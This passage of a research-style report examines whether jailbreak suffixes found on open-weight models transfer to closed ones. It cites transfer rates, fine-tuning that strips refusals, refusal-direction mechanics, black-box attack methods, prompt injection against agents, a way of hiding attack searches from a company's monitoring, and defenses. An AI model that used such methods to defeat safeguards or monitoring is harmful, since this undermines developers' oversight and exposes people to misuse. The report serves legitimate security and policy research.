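The report found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were justified or that they never would be. It recommends that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access to some models. In practice, this left developers free to publish weights. The agency recognized that waiting had a weakness, since evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the dangerous model had been released. Researchers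 discovered the transfer attack this way, using weights that were already public and could not be recalled.

### From suffixes to fine-tuning

A transferred suffix is useful to an attacker only if the closed model can do something harmful that an open model can't. Otherwise, removing the open model's refusals is simpler. NTIA cites research in which fine-tuning removed the safety features of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot for less than $200 while preserving its performance. As open models become more capable, attackers have less reason to attack closed ones, and misuse of open models becomes the larger concern.

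OpenAI faced that concern in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company assessed the larger one. The paper argues that earlier developers made a basic mistake by testing how often the released model refused harmful requests, since a determined attacker would change the model first. The OpenAI team therefore took the role of a skilled group of attackers that could spend millions of dollars on computing, enough to retrain gpt-oss but not to build an equivalent model from scratch.

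The team first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its other abilities. The team then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 without refusals, a stand-in for the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3. Kapoor and colleagues had found that earlier work lacked this comparison.

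On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the released version of gpt-oss used without web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk without greatly advancing what open models could do, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

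The study is much stronger evidence about misuse than a refusal rate, but its authors acknowledge a flaw in the comparison with other open models. They retrained only gpt-oss, so the other models could probably be made more dangerous than their scores suggest, which would make the added risk of gpt-oss smaller than it appears. Using existing open models as the yardstick is also a problem. If a new release is acceptable as long as it is about as dangerous as the last, small increases can add up to a large one. NTIA warned in 2024 that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

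OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the two questions the company asked before release. One was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The other was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The company answered no to the first question and found little sign of such an advance. Neither question covers whether the weights of gpt-oss would help people attack closed models.

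Marginal risk remains the standard for judging open releases in 2026, but researchers complain that few evaluations apply it properly. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most don't systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models. The framework also warns that a comparison made at release can become outdated, because users can later fine-tune the model and weaken its protections further. Its example is DeepSeek R1, whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can jailbreak it. The framework reserves the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. That is a sensible way to look for dangerous abilities, but it could miss a less capable open model whose main danger is its resemblance to another developer's closed model.

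## Whether suffixes found on open models still work on closed ones

An open model can put another company's closed model at risk in this way only if suffixes found on the open model still work on the closed one. The early evidence for this came from a single team, and other researchers soon had trouble reproducing it.

### Attempts to repeat the 2023 result

About two months after GCG appeared, Robey and colleagues tried to reproduce part of the transfer experiment. They ran the search themselves on Vicuna and Llama 2 and tested the resulting suffixes on the same five closed models.

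| Source model and team | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Zou and colleagues | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna, Robey and colleagues | 28.7% | 5.6% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 24.9% |
| Llama 2, Robey and colleagues | 16.6% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 27.9% |

The GPT-3.5 figure was fairly close to the original, the PaLM-2 figure was slightly lower, and the GPT-4 figure was much lower. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 had complied with 8.0% of requests without any suffix, so the new rate of 5.6% may mean that the suffixes added nothing. Robey and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation for the lower figures was that OpenAI and Google had patched their models.

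If so, the patches must have done more than block the published strings, because Robey and colleagues had generated their own. Kolter doubted that the companies had done that much. Chance is another possible explanation, since each team ran the test only once and the search results vary between runs.

The Llama 2 figures also suggest that distillation may have helped the original transfer without being necessary for it. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, and its suffixes did better than Llama 2's on both GPT models. But Llama 2's suffixes still worked on about one request in six to GPT-3.5, and they did slightly better than Vicuna's on PaLM-2. Robey and colleagues also found no transfer between Llama 2 and Vicuna in either direction, although both descend from Meta's models.

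*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) was the most thorough early check. In the title, "universal" describes a suffix that works on every model, not one that works on many requests. Meade and colleagues repeated the search on the combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco that Zou and colleagues had used, and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They scored the answers with a classifier that detects harmful content, whereas Zou and colleagues had mostly looked for stock refusal phrases. They also subtracted each model's success rate without a suffix, so their figures measure only what the suffix added.

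Some suffixes transferred to the chatbots Guanaco and MPT-7B-Chat. On the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, they added nothing on average. Suffixes didn't even transfer between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, in either direction. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but, like Robey's team, saw little transfer to GPT-4.

They attribute the pattern to how developers had trained the models. Vicuna and the other easy targets had learned to refuse by imitating example answers. Llama 2 and Gemma had also been trained with preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. GPT-3.5 doesn't fit this explanation, because OpenAI had used preference optimization on it too, yet it was the easiest closed model to attack.

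Many of the searches also failed on the models they were run on. Two of the three suffixes that Meade and colleagues found using both sizes of Llama 2 drew no harmful answers from either model. A suffix that fails on its own source model is weak evidence about transfer. Zou and colleagues had overcome most of the smaller Llama 2's refusals with one suffix, so suffixes that work on it do exist. Meade and colleagues write that their results don't contradict those 2023 figures. They claim only that GCG does not reliably produce suffixes that transfer to most other models.

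### Newer closed models

All these experiments used models that are now several generations old. In June 2026, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr tested transfer to more recent models in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They studied prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read while working for somebody else, such as an email. They counted an attack as a success only if the agent carried out the hidden instruction, for example by sending a message.

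The researchers ran GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They then tested the resulting suffixes on seven other models, using 20 pairs of tasks (one from the user, one from the attacker) for which the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B.

| Model | Suffix made for one task pair | Suffix made for many |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
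| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Hofer and colleagues put the transfer rate within the Qwen family at roughly 25–36%, a range that leaves out the lower scores of the "Thinking" version. The attack almost always failed on models outside the family.

This is the best recent evidence against transfer to closed models. The researchers chose the task pairs because the attack had worked on the source model, so even the low figures overstate how well the attack works. But the study has limits. It used only one source model, and a very small one. Resisting a hidden instruction is also a different skill from refusing a harmful request. And OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

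Other kinds of attack have transferred better. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) reports that an attack on AI agents carried over to Gemini 2.5 Flash 56.0% of the time and to DeepSeek V3.1, an open model, 57.8% of the time. The attack failed badly on some other model families, and Llama 4 refused more often under attack than without it (30.1% against 19.2%). The strongest evidence for transfer to closed models comes from *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which reports that a later attack developed on Llama 3 succeeded 76% of the time on GPT-4o and 48% of the time on o1-preview. In the same tests, ordinary GCG suffixes succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-4o and none to GPT-4.

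The 2023 method has mostly stopped working on closed models, but attacks can still transfer to them from open models. A single string found on an open model overcame about half of the refusals of OpenAI's o1-preview, which was one of the company's most advanced models when it came out in 2024.

### What predicts transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked inside the models for an explanation of these uneven results. As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The refusal direction is the average of these activations over many harmful requests minus their average over many harmless ones. Adding it to the activations for a harmless request makes the model refuse, and removing it from the activations for a harmful request makes the model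 more willing to answer.

Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four small open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried them on the other requests. In three of the models, the best predictor of success was how far the suffix pushed the activations away from the refusal direction. In the fourth, Vicuna, the request mattered more, and requests that strongly activated the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the original made little difference. A successful suffix seems to act on the refusal rather than the subject of the request, which would explain how one string can work on so many topics.

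Most of the study concerns transfer between requests on one model, but the researchers also tested transfer between two models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes found on Llama, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama. Transfer from Qwen to Llama succeeded too rarely to show what predicted it. So transfer depends heavily on how well the target model resists, and a company can reduce it by improving its own model, whatever others publish. However, the study included no closed models, and one pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule.

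Another possibility is that suffixes transfer when two models process text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts that a model represented most similarly. They then measured how far two models' lists agreed:

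$$m=\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}$$

*G* is the set of links between neighboring prompts in one model, and *G′* is the corresponding set for the other. The top of the fraction counts the links the models share, and the bottom counts every link found in at least one of them. Suppose a certain prompt has 100 neighbors in each model, and 50 of them are the same. There are then 150 different neighbors, and the overlap for that prompt is 50/150, or one third. Since the prompts are harmless, the measure doesn't depend on how the models refuse.

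The researchers compared these scores with the results of about 10,000 jailbreak prompts of many kinds, mostly not GCG suffixes. Transfer was never weak between very similar models, but it varied between dissimilar ones. "Transfer" here measures how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts whether it will work on the other, so a high transfer score doesn't mean that most jailbreaks succeed.

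Angell and colleagues also tested distillation directly. In three pairs of open models, they trained one model on the other's answers to harmless questions, which made the two more similar and increased transfer between them. This is much better evidence for the distillation account than the 2023 figures, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves.

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, September 2026) used a different measure of similarity and covered only GCG suffixes. Within model families, transfer rose with similarity, with a correlation of 0.91. Between families the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs had somewhat less transfer. Similarity therefore seems to predict transfer well within a family but poorly between models from different developers.

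### Defenses against transferred suffixes

AnchorRep is a defense that Wertheizer and colleagues designed against transfer. They tested it on five open models with 2,000 attacks developed on 20 source models. At most 1.1% of the attacks succeeded on any defended model. The largest improvement was on Mistral, where 36% had succeeded before. The defense was less effective against an attack written in ordinary language and aimed directly at the defended model. On Llama 3, that attack's success rate fell only from 50% to 42%.

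*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate below 0.01% for suffix attacks on the open models it defended. The defense interferes with the search for a suffix, so it protects the model that has it. It could also protect closed models if every open model had it, but attackers can keep searching for suffixes on the many that don't.

Neither team tested a commercial closed model. Still, a company could apply defenses like these to its own model instead of relying on other developers to withhold their weights.

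### Whether attackers need an open model

Even when a transferred suffix works, it adds to the danger only if attackers lack an equally good method that needs no open weights. On the evidence so far, they usually have a better one. Robey and colleagues compared GCG with PAIR, which needs only the target's replies. PAIR succeeded on 50% of requests to GPT-4, while transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on 1%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports that PAIR's jailbreaks also transferred to other models more readily than GCG's on every target except GPT-3.5.

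The 2026 agent test by Hofer and colleagues had similar results. It compared GCG with TAP, a black-box search method descended from PAIR. On Qwen3-4B, where GCG had full access to the weights, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%. On GPT-5, TAP's success rate was only 4.7%, but at least one of four attempts worked in 30% of the task pairs. Transferred GCG suffixes succeeded less than 1% of the time.

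Hofer and colleagues also replaced GCG's gradient with random guesses, and the attack did about as well. The gradient may therefore contribute little, at least for this kind of attack. This doesn't show that weights are unnecessary, because the random version still checked each guess against the model's exact probabilities, which companies don't normally reveal.

The black-box method TAP needs a second language model to write the attacks, and its results on GPT-5 depended on the strength of that model. Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 itself. When the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote the attacks, the success rate of attacks meant to work on many tasks fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. Robey used Mixtral, an open model, to write attacks for PAIR, another black-box method. Open models can therefore help attackers write attacks even when suffixes don't transfer, though closed models can do the same job.

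People can also find jailbreaks by hand, as experts at the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.5 in six hours. All this evidence weakens the claim that transferred suffixes add much harm.

Transfer also lets an attacker hide the search from the company, an advantage that success rates don't measure. A black-box search sends its failed attempts to the company, which may notice them when it checks accounts. Someone who searches on a downloaded model can send the company only the finished suffix. This would matter most where the company monitors closely but the model's refusals are weak. If the refusals are strong, the suffix will probably fail anyway.

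### Whether withholding new weights would help

Attackers would still have the models that are already public if developers kept future weights private, which weakens the argument's last step, that doing so would reduce the harm. Llama 3 is the clearest example. Meta published it months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and Huang and colleagues used it as the source model for their attack on o1-preview, so a ban on all new open models after Llama 3 would not have prevented that attack.

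Wertheizer and colleagues make the opposing point that each new open model gives attackers one more source of suffixes to try. The strength of this argument depends on whether suffixes from old models gradually stop working on new closed ones. If they do, attackers will need new open models, and withholding those would eventually deprive them of useful sources.

Hofer and colleagues say the failure on GPT-5 shows how hard it is to transfer these attacks "across large capability gaps", which would mean that small, old models become less useful to attackers as closed models improve. But their Qwen results suggest that the gap is not the main obstacle. Suffixes still worked about a quarter of the time on the largest Qwen model they tested, which has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the model the suffixes were found on. Belonging to the same family seems to have mattered more than being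 of similar size.

If that is right, the new releases to worry about are those that closely resemble a closed model, whether or not they are especially powerful. In the agent test, success rates were above 20% between closely related models and mostly below 2% between unrelated ones. Withholding the weights of a closely related model could then meaningfully protect the closed one, because older public weights would be a poor substitute.

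Such a model could appear if a company published a smaller relative of its own closed product. To judge the risk before release, the company could use both sets of weights to measure how similar the models are and test whether suffixes found on one work on the other. Outsiders can't measure the similarity, because that requires the closed model's activations. Testing whether suffixes transfer would fill the gap in OpenAI's release questions for gpt-oss.

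The other way is for somebody else to imitate the closed model, as Vicuna's makers did with ChatGPT. The closed model's developer may not know about the imitation until it is public. Blocking harmful answers wouldn't prevent the resemblance, since Angell and colleagues produced it using harmless answers. A rule on releases would have to cover small teams that fine-tune models already in circulation, because a rule that applied only to large developers would miss these imitations. It is hard to estimate how much such a rule would protect closed models, because Angell and colleagues measured the effect only between open models, without the filters and account checks that surround a commercial product.
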